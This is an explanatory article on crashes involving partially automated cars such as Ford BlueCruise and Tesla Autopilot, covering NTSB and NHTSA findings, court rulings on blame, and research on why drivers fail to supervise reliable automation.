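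The road was straight, dry and lit, and traffic was light. The NTSB calculated that the Honda was in clear view from 1,300 feet away, or about 12 seconds at the Ford's speed. To stop from 75 mph on a dry road, a driver has to start reacting about 3.9 seconds before impact. An attentive driver could therefore have taken eight seconds to realize that the Honda wasn't moving and still stopped in time.

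The car's data show that it alerted this driver to look at the road 29 seconds before the crash and again 8 seconds before it. Each alert meant that he had looked away for at least five seconds, and possibly eight, without a break. When the later alert came, the Honda was still about 267 metres ahead, and he had twice the time he needed to stop.

For the last five seconds, the car recorded the direction of his gaze five times a second.

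| Seconds before impact | Where the driver was looking |
|---|---|
| 5.0 to 3.6 | Centre screen |
| 3.6 to 3.2 | Road |
| 3.2 to 1.6 | Centre screen |
| 1.6 to 1.2 | Road |
| 1.2 to 0.2 | Centre screen |
| 0.2 to 0 | Road |

He looked at the road for a total of 1.0 second, never for more than 0.4 seconds at a time. (One passage in the NTSB's report gives the total as 0.4 seconds, apparently by mistake, since the report's breakdown adds up to 1.0.) Ford's monitoring system classed him as attentive throughout because even a brief look at the road reset its alert timer.

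He had his last good chance to avoid the crash or reduce its severity when he looked up 3.6 seconds before impact. If he had recognised the danger at once, reacted in 1.5 seconds and braked at 7 metres per second squared, he would have hit the Honda at about 26 mph instead of 75. He might instead have steered around it, which takes about 2.4 seconds. When he next looked up, 1.6 seconds before impact, he had time to do little more than touch the brake.

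The danger would have been hard to recognise in 0.4 seconds, though. The NTSB cites experiments in which people watched very short clips of driving scenes. When half the clips contained a hazard, viewers could usually spot a sudden, obvious one in 0.45 seconds or less. When only 1% of the clips did, they missed 57% of the hazards. A quiet highway at ten at night is much closer to the second case. A stationary car is also less obvious than one that swerves into the lane, because from a distance it looks much like a moving car. The main clue is that its image grows as the driver approaches, and the Honda's grew by only about an eighth in that time.

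The driver failed to respond to the Honda in time because he had looked away for so long that he had to understand the whole scene in a fraction of a second, not because he was slow to react. The NTSB estimates that his eyes were off the road for 14 to 20 seconds in roughly the last half-minute.

### The driver who got around the Honda

A woman in a Chevrolet Cruze reached the Honda shortly before the Ford did. Her car had no cruise control, and she was driving at about 65 to 70 mph. She quickly changed lanes to the right, narrowly missed the Honda and then saw the crash in her mirror.

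That is good evidence that an attentive driver could avoid the Honda, but she only narrowly missed it, which suggests that it wasn't easy to recognise as a stopped car. She didn't remember seeing any lights on it, although the NTSB concluded from the bulbs and police video that at least some were probably lit. She was also about to take the next exit, so she may already have been thinking about moving right.

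She estimated that she changed lanes 5 to 15 seconds before the crash. Even five seconds is more than the 3.9 the Ford's driver needed to stop, so he probably could have seen the Honda in time. Her lane change could have warned him if he had seen it, but he may have been looking at the screen when it happened, just before the alert at eight seconds.

The Ford's driver told police at the scene, "I saw a black thing, and that's about all." About two weeks later he told Ford that he had definitely been paying attention to the road, though he might have glanced at the navigation screen. He may have believed this, because he did keep looking up. He declined, through his lawyer, to speak to the NTSB.

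The NTSB attributed the driver's distraction to overreliance on BlueCruise. He knew the system well, and he kept looking back at the screen after two alerts. The inference is reasonable, because a driver who looked away for four of every five seconds while steering by hand would probably drift out of the lane. But people also stare at navigation screens in ordinary cars, and the data can't show what this driver would have done in one. The NTSB also couldn't obtain the records for a second phone he was carrying, so it can't rule out that he had used it earlier in the drive.

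Nobody knows why the Honda had stopped. Its driver, who died, had nearly four times the blood alcohol level at which Texas presumes a driver is impaired, and the NTSB says this may have been the reason.

### Philadelphia: alcohol, speed and probably a phone

The Philadelphia crash is a less clear example of how automation affects drivers, because much else was wrong. The driver was 23 and had been drinking. About three and a half hours after the crash, a hospital test found 0.126 grams of alcohol per decilitre of serum, the liquid part of the blood. The NTSB divided this by 1.2 to estimate the level in whole blood, then added 0.01 to 0.025 grams per decilitre for each hour since the crash to account for the alcohol her body would have eliminated. The estimated level at the time of the crash was about 0.14 to 0.19, roughly double Pennsylvania's 0.08 standard.

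A laboratory also found THC, the main psychoactive substance in cannabis, in her blood. The THC may have made her more impaired, but frequent users can have similar levels long after the effects wear off, and the laboratory report doesn't record when the sample was taken.

The NTSB says only that she was "likely" using her phone, because the evidence is strong but indirect. The car's driver-facing camera saved one picture, two seconds before impact. It shows her facing forward with her eyes open. Her left hand is holding a dark, straight-edged object near the top of the steering wheel, with her thumb wrapped around it. The car recorded her as looking through the windshield for the five seconds before the crash, but the NTSB found that the system can't distinguish looking at a phone held there from looking at the road behind it. Phone records rule out a call or text message at that moment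 but don't cover most apps, and investigators never got access to the phone.

Her speed took away most of the time she had to respond. She was driving about 71 mph in a 45 mph work zone, on a curve where a driver could see the stopped Elantra from at least 524 feet away if no other traffic blocked the view. The table compares this sight distance with the stopping time for a driver who reacts in 1.5 seconds and brakes hard.

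| Speed | Clear view of the Elantra | Time needed to stop | Time to spare |
|---|---|---|---|
| 71 mph (her speed) | 5.0 s | 3.8 s | About 1 s |
| 65 mph | 5.5 s | 3.6 s | About 2 s |
| 45 mph (the limit) | 7.9 s | 2.9 s | About 5 s |

At 71 mph, even a sober driver who was watching the road would have had only about a second to spare. The swerving Hyundai Genesis may have blocked the view, leaving even less time. At the speed limit, the same driver could have taken five seconds to understand the situation. The NTSB likewise says that an attentive driver travelling at the limit would probably have had time to start avoiding the crash.

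She told police that the car was in "auto drive" and that she had been doing no more than 64 mph. The car had been doing about 78 mph less than a minute and a half earlier. She may have wanted to understate her speed, or she may not have known it.

Overreliance is a weaker explanation here than in San Antonio. The NTSB infers it partly from how the driver seems to have held the phone, in a position that avoided alerts, and from an alert 26 seconds before the crash. But the agency never interviewed her and doesn't know how much experience she had with BlueCruise. Someone that drunk might well have failed to react in an ordinary car too.

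### Williston, Mountain View and Tempe

Long before the Ford crashes, investigators had found drivers who had plenty of time to step in but didn't. On a clear day in May 2016, near Williston, Florida, a Tesla Model S on Autopilot hit a truck crossing the highway, killing the Tesla's driver. He had set the cruise control to 74 mph. NHTSA calculated that the truck should have been visible for at least seven seconds, nearly twice the time needed to stop from that speed. He did nothing to avoid it. His last known action was to raise the set speed, less than two minutes before the crash.

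In March 2018 a Tesla on Autopilot steered into a highway barrier in Mountain View, California, killing its driver. According to the NTSB, he had been playing a game on his phone with the system on. The agency calls this intentional misuse, as opposed to mind-wandering from having too little to do. The two are hard to tell apart after a crash without evidence such as phone data. In each of its earlier Level 2 investigations, the NTSB cited inattention or distraction stemming from overreliance as part of the probable cause.

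Unlike the driver in Mountain View, the woman behind the wheel in the Tempe crash five days earlier was working for Uber, supervising a test car that was meant to drive itself. The car hit and killed Elaine Herzberg as she pushed a bicycle across the road at night. The system had first detected Herzberg 5.6 seconds before impact but kept changing how it classified her. Although watching the road was the operator's job, federal investigators found that she had spent much of the trip looking at her phone, and she looked up only about a second before the car hit Herzberg.

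### How long were hazards visible in Autopilot crashes?

A few well-known crashes might not be typical. NHTSA's EA22002 investigation began with Teslas hitting parked emergency vehicles and grew to cover many more Autopilot crashes. For 109 of them, NHTSA worked out how long the hazard had been visible to the driver.

| Time the hazard was visible | Crashes | Share |
|---|---|---|
| 10 seconds or more | 19 | 17% |
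| 5 to 10 seconds | 40 | 37% |
| 2 to 5 seconds | 42 | 39% |
| Less than 2 seconds | 8 | 7% |

In 59 of the 109 crashes, or 54%, the hazard was visible for at least five seconds. Five seconds is enough to stop from 75 mph on a dry road, with about a second to spare, but not on a wet one. When the hazard was visible for two to five seconds, whether the driver could have stopped depends on the speed. Three seconds is enough at 45 mph but not at 75. With less than two seconds, hardly any driver could have stopped from an ordinary speed, although NHTSA points out that a quick reaction could still have made the crash less severe.

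NHTSA also examined vehicle data from 135 crashes. In 82% of them, the driver either didn't brake or braked less than a second before impact. NHTSA had detailed data on eleven of the crashes into emergency and road-maintenance vehicles that started the investigation. None of those drivers took evasive action between five and two seconds before impact, when it would have helped most.

The 82% covers only drivers who crashed, so it isn't the share of all Autopilot drivers who react too late. Drivers who braked in good time mostly didn't crash, and NHTSA's figures can't show how many of them there were. The figures do show that lack of time doesn't explain most of these crashes, with the caveat that a hazard can be visible for ten seconds without looking like one, as may have happened at first with the Honda in San Antonio.

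### When the driver presses the accelerator

In some crashes, the driver acted but made things worse. On 19 June 2026, a Tesla Model 3 was travelling along a residential street in Katy, Texas, with FSD (Supervised) on. The street ended at a junction where drivers had to turn right. The car went straight on, crossed a lawn and broke through the brick wall of a house, killing Martha Avila, 76, who was standing in her front room.

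According to NTSB's *Passenger Vehicle Collision with Residence* (2026), the car's data show that the driver had overridden FSD by pressing the accelerator all the way down. The car was going more than 70 mph when it crashed, on a road with a 30 mph limit. If it sped up from about 30 mph, gaining 5 metres per second every second, it would have taken about three and a half seconds to reach 70, so he probably held the pedal down for several seconds rather than brushing it by accident.

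Condon (2026) reports in *Runaway Tesla that crashed into a grandmother’s living room* that the driver had told police the self-driving software was on. That fits the NTSB's finding, since FSD can stay on while the driver presses the accelerator.

The headline on Condon's article goes further than the evidence in saying that a human was steering. The NTSB mentions only the accelerator, not who or what was steering, which matters because the car failed to make a turn. The NTSB also doesn't say why the driver pressed the pedal. He may have mistaken it for the brake, as drivers of ordinary cars sometimes do, or had a medical emergency, or meant to accelerate. If he was trying to brake, then he did try to intervene in Katy but pressed the wrong pedal.

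The NTSB described these findings as preliminary when it published them in July 2026, and it had not determined a probable cause. Condon reports that NHTSA was also investigating the crash, as one of 46 special investigations of crashes involving Tesla's driver assistance over the past decade. The pedal data make it unlikely that FSD alone caused the crash, but they don't show whether FSD should have steered differently or limited the speed.

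### A driver who said he was asleep

The driver who injured two officers at the freeway closure in Fairfield, California, said he had been asleep with FSD on. In early reports, his own account was the only source for both claims.

The car's logs can show whether FSD was on, but without cabin camera footage it is hard to tell whether the driver was asleep. He had little to gain by inventing this, since falling asleep at the wheel is a serious admission, but after injuring two people he may also have wanted to suggest that the software was in charge.

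If both parts of his account are true, it hardly matters how long the closure was visible, because a sleeping driver can't see even a line of flares. A driver who is only distracted may look up in time, as the driver in San Antonio nearly did.

### What the NTSB blamed

The NTSB investigates why crashes happen and how to prevent them, but it doesn't decide who is legally liable. For each Ford crash, it stated a probable cause and listed the contributing factors.

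- **San Antonio:** The probable cause was the driver's failure to respond, because of distraction that stemmed from overreliance on BlueCruise. The inability of Ford's system to detect the Honda and respond to it contributed, as did the Honda's position in the lane.
- **Philadelphia:** The probable cause was the driver's failure to respond, because of alcohol and distraction, the latter stemming from overreliance and misuse. Her speed contributed, and so did Ford's failure to integrate its speed-limiting system properly with BlueCruise.

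The NTSB lists the driver first in both findings, but it describes Ford's part differently, citing a limitation of the car in San Antonio and a design decision in Philadelphia. The Mach-E has a cruise control mode that adjusts the car's speed to match the speed limits it reads, and Ford let drivers use BlueCruise without it. The car's speed in Philadelphia shows that this mode was off.

Switching it on might not have helped much. Ford lets drivers set it to allow up to 20 mph over the limit, so the car could still have been doing 65 mph in the work zone. That would have given the driver about two seconds to spare instead of one, so the NTSB asked Ford to change that margin as well as connect the two systems.

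The NTSB addressed two of its six new recommendations to Ford, three to NHTSA and one to the Department of Transportation. Its chairwoman, Jennifer Homendy, said that manufacturers and regulators must make sure that companies design, monitor and implement these systems safely (NTSB, 2026). This is consistent with blaming the drivers first, because the NTSB can't do much about the next distracted driver, while Ford can change every new car it sells.

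The NTSB also criticised NHTSA over drunk driving. A 2021 law required NHTSA to issue a rule by November 2024 putting technology to prevent impaired driving in all new passenger cars. According to the NTSB, NHTSA missed the deadline and still had no date for a final rule. The rule would have come too late for the 2022 Mach-E in Philadelphia, but it could prevent similar crashes.

NHTSA reached a broadly similar view of Autopilot. When it closed EA22002, the agency said it had found at least 13 fatal crashes in which foreseeable driver misuse apparently played a role. It also described a gap between what drivers expected of the system and what it could do. Calling the misuse foreseeable places part of the blame on Tesla as well as the driver, because a company can design against behaviour it can predict.

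### What courts decided

Only the operator faced criminal charges over the Tempe crash. Prosecutors decided in 2019 that they had no basis for charging Uber. In 2020 they charged the operator with negligent homicide. She pleaded guilty in 2023 to endangerment, a lesser offence, and the judge gave her three years of supervised probation.

Federal investigators had criticised Uber for poor oversight of its operators and for doing too little about the risk that they would stop paying attention. A criminal court decides whether a particular defendant committed a particular crime, not how to divide responsibility among everyone who contributed. Uber wasn't a defendant, so the court never had to weigh the company's part, and the outcome doesn't mean that Uber did nothing wrong.

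In *Benavides v. Tesla*, a civil jury divided responsibility for a 2019 crash in Key Largo, Florida. A Tesla Model S on Autopilot ran through a junction and hit a parked vehicle while the driver was reaching for a phone he had dropped. The crash killed Naibel Benavides Leon, who was 22, and badly injured her boyfriend, Dillon Angulo.

In August 2025, a federal jury in Miami found the driver 67% responsible and Tesla 33%. It put the victims' losses at about $129 million. Tesla's share was about $43 million, and the jury added $200 million in punitive damages, which are meant to punish and deter, bringing the total against Tesla to about $243 million.

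The driver had his foot on the accelerator, as in Katy. Tesla argued that this overrode Autopilot's control of the speed, that he alone was at fault and that no car of the time could have prevented the crash. The victims' lawyers argued that Tesla had oversold Autopilot and let drivers use it on roads it wasn't designed for. The jury seems to have accepted much of both arguments. Tesla said it would appeal, so the percentages and sums may not be final. Other juries may also divide responsibility differently.

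### Do people blame drivers too readily?

Awad and colleagues (2020), in *Drivers are blamed more than their automated cars when both make mistakes*, asked ordinary people to assign blame for hypothetical crashes in which a person and a machine shared control of a car that killed a pedestrian. When only one of them had made a mistake, people mainly blamed that one. When both had, people blamed the driver more than the machine, and blamed the machine less than when it alone was at fault.

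Beckers and colleagues (2022) looked more directly at drivers who had little chance to act. Their paper, *Drivers of partially automated vehicles are blamed for crashes that they cannot reasonably avoid*, reports that people still mainly blamed the driver, even though they recognised that automation had made the driver less able to avoid the crash.

These were reactions to short descriptions, whereas a jury may hear weeks of evidence. Jurors hear from engineers, see internal documents and may learn how a company advertised its system, which could shift blame towards the manufacturer. Still, the jury in *Benavides* also assigned most of the responsibility to the driver.

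The experiments matter most for crashes in which the driver had very little time to react, such as the eight in EA22002 where the hazard was visible for less than two seconds, or a pedestrian crossing where the car doesn't brake. They don't show that it was unfair to blame the driver in San Antonio, who had 12 seconds and two alerts. To judge a driver fairly, an investigator should first work out how much time an attentive person would have had, then ask what the driver was doing.

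### The manufacturers' argument and the reply

Manufacturers argue that they tell drivers plainly in their manuals to watch the road. A driver who picks up a phone or gets drunk has ignored the instructions and often broken the law. Such drivers also kill people in cars without automation. According to the NTSB, crashes involving alcohol-impaired drivers killed 12,429 people in the United States in 2023. On this view, it makes little sense to blame a car for failing to do what its manual says it can't do.

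The argument is strong when the driver knew the rules and had plenty of time, as in San Antonio. It is weaker when the manufacturer left out something the driver needed to know. Ford's manual didn't say that above 65 mph, the car's cruise control would not respond to stationary vehicles.

The NTSB replies that instructions have had limited success at keeping drivers attentive, so manufacturers should design systems that keep them involved. It notes that unfamiliarity with the system wasn't a factor in either Ford crash or in its earlier Level 2 investigations. This partly supports the manufacturers, because a driver who knows the rules and ignores them deserves more blame than one who was never told. But it also means that a clearer manual or a better dealership demonstration probably wouldn't have prevented those crashes.

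Manufacturers can also often tell from the car's sensors that a driver isn't following the instructions. On the Williston trip, Autopilot was on for 37 minutes, and the car detected the driver's hands turning the wheel for a total of 25 seconds. The sensor registered only force on the wheel, so he may have held it lightly for longer, and a driver can watch the road without touching the wheel. But the sensor data gave at least a reason to doubt that he was supervising the car as Tesla expected, and Autopilot stayed on until the car hit the truck.

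## Why is it hard to watch a system that almost always works?

People are bad at watching for something that rarely happens, and the driver of a reliable Level 2 car has to do that. Psychologists began studying the problem in radar operators during the Second World War, and engineers later encountered it in chemical plants and cockpits. Their work suggests four reasons a supervising driver may fail: attention fades with time, skills fade without use, a person who isn't doing a task loses track of it, and a person who trusts a machine checks it less. Any of these could have affected the driver in San Antonio, who had driven his Ford nearly 12,000 miles and kept looking back at the screen.

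### Mackworth's clock

During the Second World War, British airborne radar observers searched the Bay of Biscay for German submarines. They were well trained and had every reason to concentrate, but they missed more submarines the longer they watched, according to *Vigilance and Target Detection*, a chapter from the US National Research Council. The Royal Air Force asked the psychologist Norman Mackworth to find out why.

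Shalev's *Mackworth's clock is still ticking* describes a simple test that Mackworth built. A pointer moved around a blank circle, one step every second. It skipped a step 12 times in 20 minutes, or about once in every hundred steps, and the person watching had to report each skip. Some people watched for two hours.

Their accuracy fell by about 10% in the first half-hour and then more slowly. Later experiments found the same pattern in many other tasks, and psychologists call it the vigilance decrement. In most of these tasks, the decline ended within 20 to 35 minutes. A half-hour break fully restored performance.

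Advance warnings helped much less. Mackworth told one group to expect more signals once an aircraft entered a danger zone, but this made no difference. Another group got a telephone call after an hour urging them to try harder, and they improved sharply. The call may have worked mainly because it interrupted the task, as *The vigilance decrement* (2025), a review of 75 years of research, suggests. A carmaker's instruction to stay attentive comes before the drive, like the briefing about the danger zone.

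Psychologists still disagree about what declines. One possibility is that tired watchers become worse at telling a signal from ordinary events. Another is that they can tell the difference as well as before but want more evidence before they report anything. To illustrate the second possibility, suppose a driver scores everything the car does by how wrong it looks. Normal behaviour averages 0 and real failures average 3, with a standard deviation of 1 in both cases. A driver who steps in when the score exceeds 1.5 misses about 7% of failures and steps in needlessly on about 7% of normal occasions. Raising the threshold to 2.5 reduces needless interventions to 0.6% of normal occasions but increases missed failures to 31%.

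Two experiments in 1963 gave conflicting results on why people miss more signals the longer they watch. One found that people's threshold for reporting a signal rose, and the other that they got worse at telling signals apart. The National Research Council chapter concludes that a higher threshold is often the cause, and that the ability to tell signals apart declines mainly in very demanding tasks. People may also stop paying attention for a while. Beckers and colleagues cite research showing that drivers' minds wander when driving is monotonous, as it often is with automation on.

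The 10% figure from Mackworth's clock doesn't carry over to driving. A child in the road is much easier to notice than a pointer that moves slightly too far. But the pointer skipped every 100 seconds on average, while a driver may wait weeks for a dangerous failure, and people in these experiments missed more signals when signals were rarer.

### The ironies of automation

Bainbridge (1983) pointed out in *Ironies of Automation* that designers automate a job partly because they think people are unreliable, but then leave people to do whatever the designers couldn't automate. That may well be the hardest part. She was writing mainly about industrial plants, with some examples from aircraft.

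Operators lose skill without practice. An experienced operator can move an industrial plant to a new setting with a few smooth adjustments, while a beginner overshoots and has to correct repeatedly. An expert who has spent years watching a machine may have become a beginner again, yet has to take over just when something has gone wrong and the job requires more skill than usual. A driver who rarely steers by hand could face the same problem when only a swerve will avoid a stopped car.

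Taking over also requires knowing what is going on. Bainbridge noted that operators sometimes came into the control room 15 to 30 minutes before their shift to get a feel for the process. Drivers need much less time, because traffic is simpler than a chemical plant and they can see it through the windscreen. But they may have only three seconds, so they have to decide with very little information.

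Automation can also hide a developing fault by compensating for it, so everything looks normal until the system reaches its limit. For example, automatic steering might correct for a slow puncture, and the driver would not feel the pull on the wheel that would have revealed it.

*Ironies of Automation* argues from other people's experiments, and Bainbridge overstated one of them. Citing Mackworth, she wrote that it is "humanly impossible" to monitor for unlikely abnormalities, but people in several comparable experiments still caught more than half of the signals after an hour or more. That detection rate would nonetheless be terrible for someone watching for pedestrians.

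Her advice on very fast failures is stricter than anything regulators ask of Level 2 systems. She wrote that a process that can fail within a few seconds needs a reliable automatic response. If engineers can't provide one and the consequences of failure are unacceptable, they shouldn't build the process. Many of the failures described so far gave drivers only a few seconds to react. However, society accepts considerable risk from ordinary cars, so "unacceptable" is harder to define on a road than in a nuclear plant.

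### Out of the loop

A person doing a task has to keep using what they see. A driver changing lanes by hand checks for a van behind, judges its speed and decides whether there is room. A supervising driver can look at the same van without registering its speed or whether there is room, because the car makes the decision. This loss of awareness and readiness in someone who watches a task instead of doing it is called the out-of-the-loop problem.

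Endsley and Kiris (1995) gave people a navigation task in which an expert system, a program that makes or recommends decisions, did some of the work and then failed. People who had been less aware of the situation took longer to decide what to do after the failure. How much awareness they lost depended largely on how much control they had kept. Endsley and Kiris concluded that the most likely cause of this loss was the shift from active to passive processing of information.

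That is decent evidence for the mechanism, but choosing a route is slower and more deliberate than braking for a pedestrian. The findings also don't establish the best amount of automation. According to *Human Performance Consequences of Automated Decision Aids*, few studies had systematically tested whether leaving people with part of the task is a good compromise, and their results were mixed.

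Automatic steering also creates a more physical problem. In manual driving, the eyes guide the hands, and automatic steering breaks that link. *Hazard perception in manual and hands-off Level 2 driving*, a simulator study, cites an experiment by Navarro and colleagues in which drivers had to avoid an obstacle. When drivers with automatic steering took over, they were less stable and had a lower time-to-collision than manual drivers. They had looked further down the road more often, so a simple measure of gaze might have made them seem better prepared.

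### Why people stop checking

Overreliance means trusting automation more than its reliability warrants, and so checking it too little. Raja Parasuraman and Victor Riley classed it as a misuse of automation in 1997. An alert driver can simply decide there is no need to check, so overreliance can begin sooner than the vigilance decrement, which takes half an hour of boredom to set in.

The psychologist Linda Skitka and her colleagues tested how people use a computerised aid that is sometimes wrong. Aviation Today's *Safety in Avionics Blindly Following the Computer* (2000) reports that some participants performed flying tasks with the aid and others used only the instruments. When the gauges showed an event and the aid gave no prompt, both groups had the same chance to notice it, but people with the aid were less vigilant. They also sometimes followed a wrong prompt when completely reliable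 instruments contradicted it.

Missing an event because the aid gave no prompt is much like missing a silent failure. The driver could see that the car isn't slowing for a stop sign, but takes the lack of an alert to mean that nothing is wrong. Skitka attributed this partly to mental shortcuts, which people take because they usually work.

A driver can reasonably check a reliable car slightly less often than an unreliable one, because people have limited attention and it is most useful where problems are likely. But months of smooth driving can't show a driver which situations the car has never had to handle.

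### Seeing the obstacle and hitting it anyway

*Automation Expectation Mismatch* (Victor, Tivesten and colleagues, 2018) describes the best test of overreliance in cars, run by Volvo. 106 Volvo Cars employees, none of whom worked on automated driving, sat behind the wheel of an XC90 that drove itself around a test track. For 30 minutes it drove almost perfectly, following a robot-controlled XC90, usually at 70 km/h.

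Drivers were then tested with an obstacle in their lane, either an inflatable car or a full garbage bag. They could see it briefly from a curve about 14 seconds before they reached it, but the car in front then blocked their view. About three seconds before impact, that car swerved around the obstacle and left it in plain sight.

Three seconds was just enough time to avoid the obstacle. At 70 km/h, a driver who reacts in 1.5 seconds and brakes hard can stop in time if the obstacle is at least about 2.9 seconds away when they start to react. Steering around it takes about 2.4 seconds, and there was no other traffic.

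The researchers ran three experiments, with more instruction and more reminders each time.

| Experiment | Drivers | Preparation | Reminders during the drive | Hit the obstacle |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 30 | Short briefing | None | None, because the car braked by itself |
| 2 | 16 | Two-page manual | To watch the road | 5 (31%) |
| 3, eyes only | 30 | 30-minute class | To watch the road | 7 (23%) |
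| 3, eyes and hands | 30 | 30-minute class | To watch the road and hold the wheel | 9 (30%) |

The first experiment showed how quickly drivers stop paying attention without reminders. The researchers had told the drivers to supervise the car and banned phones, yet 11 of the 30 looked away from the road or closed their eyes for more than eight seconds at a time. One stared at the centre of the steering wheel for nearly 40 seconds. Another was asleep when the car reached the obstacle and, when asked afterwards to brake, pressed the accelerator. Only one driver started steering before the car braked.

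In the second experiment, drivers got a reminder when they looked away for too long, and nobody looked away for more than eight seconds. Halfway through, the car drifted slowly into the next lane, and six of the 16 drivers didn't steer it back. Fifteen minutes later, five of the 16 hit the garbage bag, although all five were looking at the road throughout the last five seconds. The drift should have warned everyone that the car made mistakes, but one warning was evidently not enough to make every driver step in.

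The third experiment tested whether better teaching would help. Most drivers attended a class between a day and two weeks beforehand, and the rest had the same training on the day of the experiment. The training covered the system's limits and included videos, one of which showed a car that didn't detect an obstacle ahead. Even so, 16 of the 60 drivers crashed. Nine of them were in the group that got reminders to hold the wheel, and seven of those nine were holding it.

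Across the last two experiments, 21 of 76 drivers (28%) hit the obstacle. The differences between the groups were small enough to be due to chance, so the study can't show that one kind of reminder was better than another.

### Why looking is not the same as being ready

Most of the drivers who crashed in the third experiment said they had realised too late that they needed to act. One remembered thinking that the car might handle the situation. A driver from the second experiment had been about to steer but expected the car to do so. These drivers had noticed the obstacle but were wrong about what the car would do.

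To avoid the obstacle, a driver had to see it, realise that the car wouldn't avoid it, and then brake or steer in time. Watching the road lets the driver see the obstacle, and holding the wheel makes the last step faster, but a driver can do both and still not realise that the car is about to fail. Bainbridge described a similar problem in control rooms, where managers made operators write down readings to keep them attentive, even though people can write down numbers without noticing what they are.

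Victor and colleagues explain the crashes with predictive processing, the theory that the brain constantly predicts what will happen and responds when a prediction turns out to be wrong. *Great expectations* (Engström, Bärgman and colleagues, 2017) applies this theory to driving. Someone driving manually who sees a garbage bag ahead predicts a collision unless they steer. A driver who trusts the automation predicts that the car will steer, so the bag doesn't alarm them until the car has clearly failed to steer in time. Victor and colleagues say that this explanation still needs testing. Some drivers may instead have looked towards the bag without perceiving it.

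The drivers' answers support the explanation based on trust. On a seven-point scale, those who crashed rated their trust in the car at 6.2 on average, compared with 3.8 for those who didn't. But they gave these ratings after encountering the obstacle, and someone who has just hit a garbage bag might report high trust to explain why they did nothing.

Some drivers were still inattentive, and looking away made a crash more likely. In the third experiment, six of the 16 drivers who crashed glanced away from the road at some point in the last five seconds, compared with only 7% of those who avoided the obstacle. But across both experiments, 15 of the 21 drivers who crashed kept their eyes on the road for the whole of the last five seconds.

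The 28% is a poor estimate of what would happen on a real road. Test leaders sat in the car, one of them as a backup driver, and some participants said that hitting a soft target in a controlled test probably wasn't dangerous. Volvo employees may also trust a Volvo more than other people do. None of the groups drove manually, so we don't know how many people would have hit the same bag when driving without the system. On the other hand, these drivers had used the system for only half an hour, while owners have months to build trust.

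The study does disprove the idea that anyone who is watching the road will step in when needed.

### When fewer failures don't mean fewer crashes

If drivers become less ready as a system improves, they can cancel out part of the improvement. A simple formula shows how:

crashes per year = failures per year × share of failures the driver misses

A failure here is an error that would cause a crash if the driver did nothing. The driver misses a failure by acting too late or not at all. The numbers below are invented, with crash rates far higher than those of real cars to keep the arithmetic easy.

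| How the system and driver behave | Failures per year | Missed | Crashes per year |
|---|---|---|---|
| Fails every month, and the driver is wary | 12 | 2% | 0.24 |
| Fails a tenth as often, and the driver relaxes a lot | 1.2 | 20% | 0.24 |
| Fails a tenth as often, and the driver relaxes a little | 1.2 | 6% | 0.07 |
| Fails a hundredth as often, and the driver never reacts | 0.12 | 100% | 0.12 |

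From the first row to the second, the system becomes ten times more reliable, but the driver becomes ten times more likely to miss a failure, so the number of crashes stays the same. If the driver in the second row missed 30% of failures instead of 20%, the more reliable car would crash 0.36 times a year, more often than the less reliable one.

The third row shows that this needn't happen. When failures fall to a tenth, crashes also fall unless the driver becomes at least ten times as likely to miss each failure. Reduced attention leads to more crashes overall only if it raises the chance of a miss more than tenfold.

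Inattentive drivers can undo only so much of the safety gained from a more reliable car, because at worst they miss every failure. A car that fails fewer than 0.24 times a year crashes less often than the car in the first row, even if its driver never steps in. The danger is therefore greatest at intermediate reliability, when the car works well enough that drivers relax but they still have to step in sometimes.

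Making the car fail more often to keep drivers alert would not solve the problem. Bainbridge rejected this idea for industrial plants because operators would stop trusting the system. In a car, it would also frighten other people on the road more often, and it might not prevent any crashes.

To find out where real systems lie, researchers would need to count the failures that drivers caught as well as the ones they missed. Suppose a fleet had 24 crashes in a year, and drivers prevented another 1,176. Drivers then missed 2% of the 1,200 failures. Crashes are fairly easy to count, but it is much harder to tell which of the many thousands of interventions prevented one, since most are routine and in some cases the car would have braked anyway.

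Researchers would then need to repeat the count as the software improved and drivers gained experience. They would have to compare similar roads, because people who come to trust a system may start using it in harder places. They would also have to account for the kinds of failure that remain. If engineers fix the obvious errors first, the rest may be harder to notice, and drivers would miss a larger share of them even if they were just as attentive.

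Manufacturers hold most of the data for such a study. The Volvo result can't replace that study, because it comes from one kind of surprise on one test track. But it does show that drivers could realistically miss 20% or 30% of failures in at least some situations.

### Raffi Krikorian's crash

One Sunday in the autumn of 2025, Raffi Krikorian was taking his son to a Boy Scouts meeting in the San Francisco Bay Area. His children were in the car, a Tesla Model X using FSD. They had made the same trip hundreds of times. Krikorian (2026) recalls in *My Self-Driving Car Crash* that something felt wrong during a turn. The steering wheel jerked one way and then the other, and the car slowed unexpectedly. He turned the wheel to take over, and the car hit a concrete wall. The car was a write-off and he had a concussion and a stiff neck, but the children were unhurt.

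Krikorian had run Uber's self-driving division, where his team trained people to intervene when a test car made a mistake, so he knew this danger better than most drivers. He first used FSD only on highways, then tried it on a local road, and it worked well enough that using it became a habit. By his account, it had driven flawlessly for three years.

His argument is close to the one behind the formula. He thinks almost perfect machines are the dangerous ones, because a machine that fails constantly keeps people alert and a perfect one needs no supervision. He writes that drivers have to "supervise systems designed to make supervision feel pointless". He also thinks companies that design for complacency should share the blame when it leads to a crash, and he sees the same pattern in people who stop checking what chatbots write.

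He also says that drivers need five to eight seconds to re-engage mentally after the automation hands back control. That is much longer than the 2.72-second average in Zhang and colleagues' review, but the two figures measure different things. A driver can grab the wheel in two seconds and still need several more seconds to understand what is happening.

The crash is less convincing than the argument. Krikorian's memory is hazy, and he relied partly on what one of his sons saw from the back seat. He had his hands on the wheel, noticed the problem and acted, so this wasn't a simple case of a driver who had stopped watching. His own steering may have contributed to the crash, as a driver's did on the Flemish roundabout. The car's logs might settle this, but he doesn't have them, and he says he can't tell whether Tesla's technology caused the crash.

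Above all, the driver's account shows how trust grows. He chose to use FSD on residential streets because it had worked elsewhere, and each uneventful drive gave him another reason to continue. He believed he hadn't become complacent, and most drivers would probably say the same after three good years.

### Are manual drivers any better?

People driving without assistance also look at their phones and daydream. If they lose attention about as often as supervising drivers do, the automation hasn't made attention worse, and it might catch some of the driver's mistakes.

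This is a good reason to compare a supervised car with an ordinary driver instead of a perfect one. But ordinary drivers have surprisingly few serious crashes. According to figures that Victor and colleagues cite, passenger cars in Sweden travel about 39 million km for each crash that causes a severe or fatal injury. One reason is probably that manual driving limits how long people can look away. A driver who stares at a screen for five seconds may feel the car leave its lane, and automatic steering removes this effective reminder to watch the road.

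In the first Volvo experiment, drivers looked away for longer than is typical in manual driving. With reminders, the difference was much smaller. So automation doesn't have to make people look away more, but the garbage bag test showed that getting their eyes back on the road solves only part of the problem. Measuring how often people look away on real roads takes longer studies with ordinary owners.

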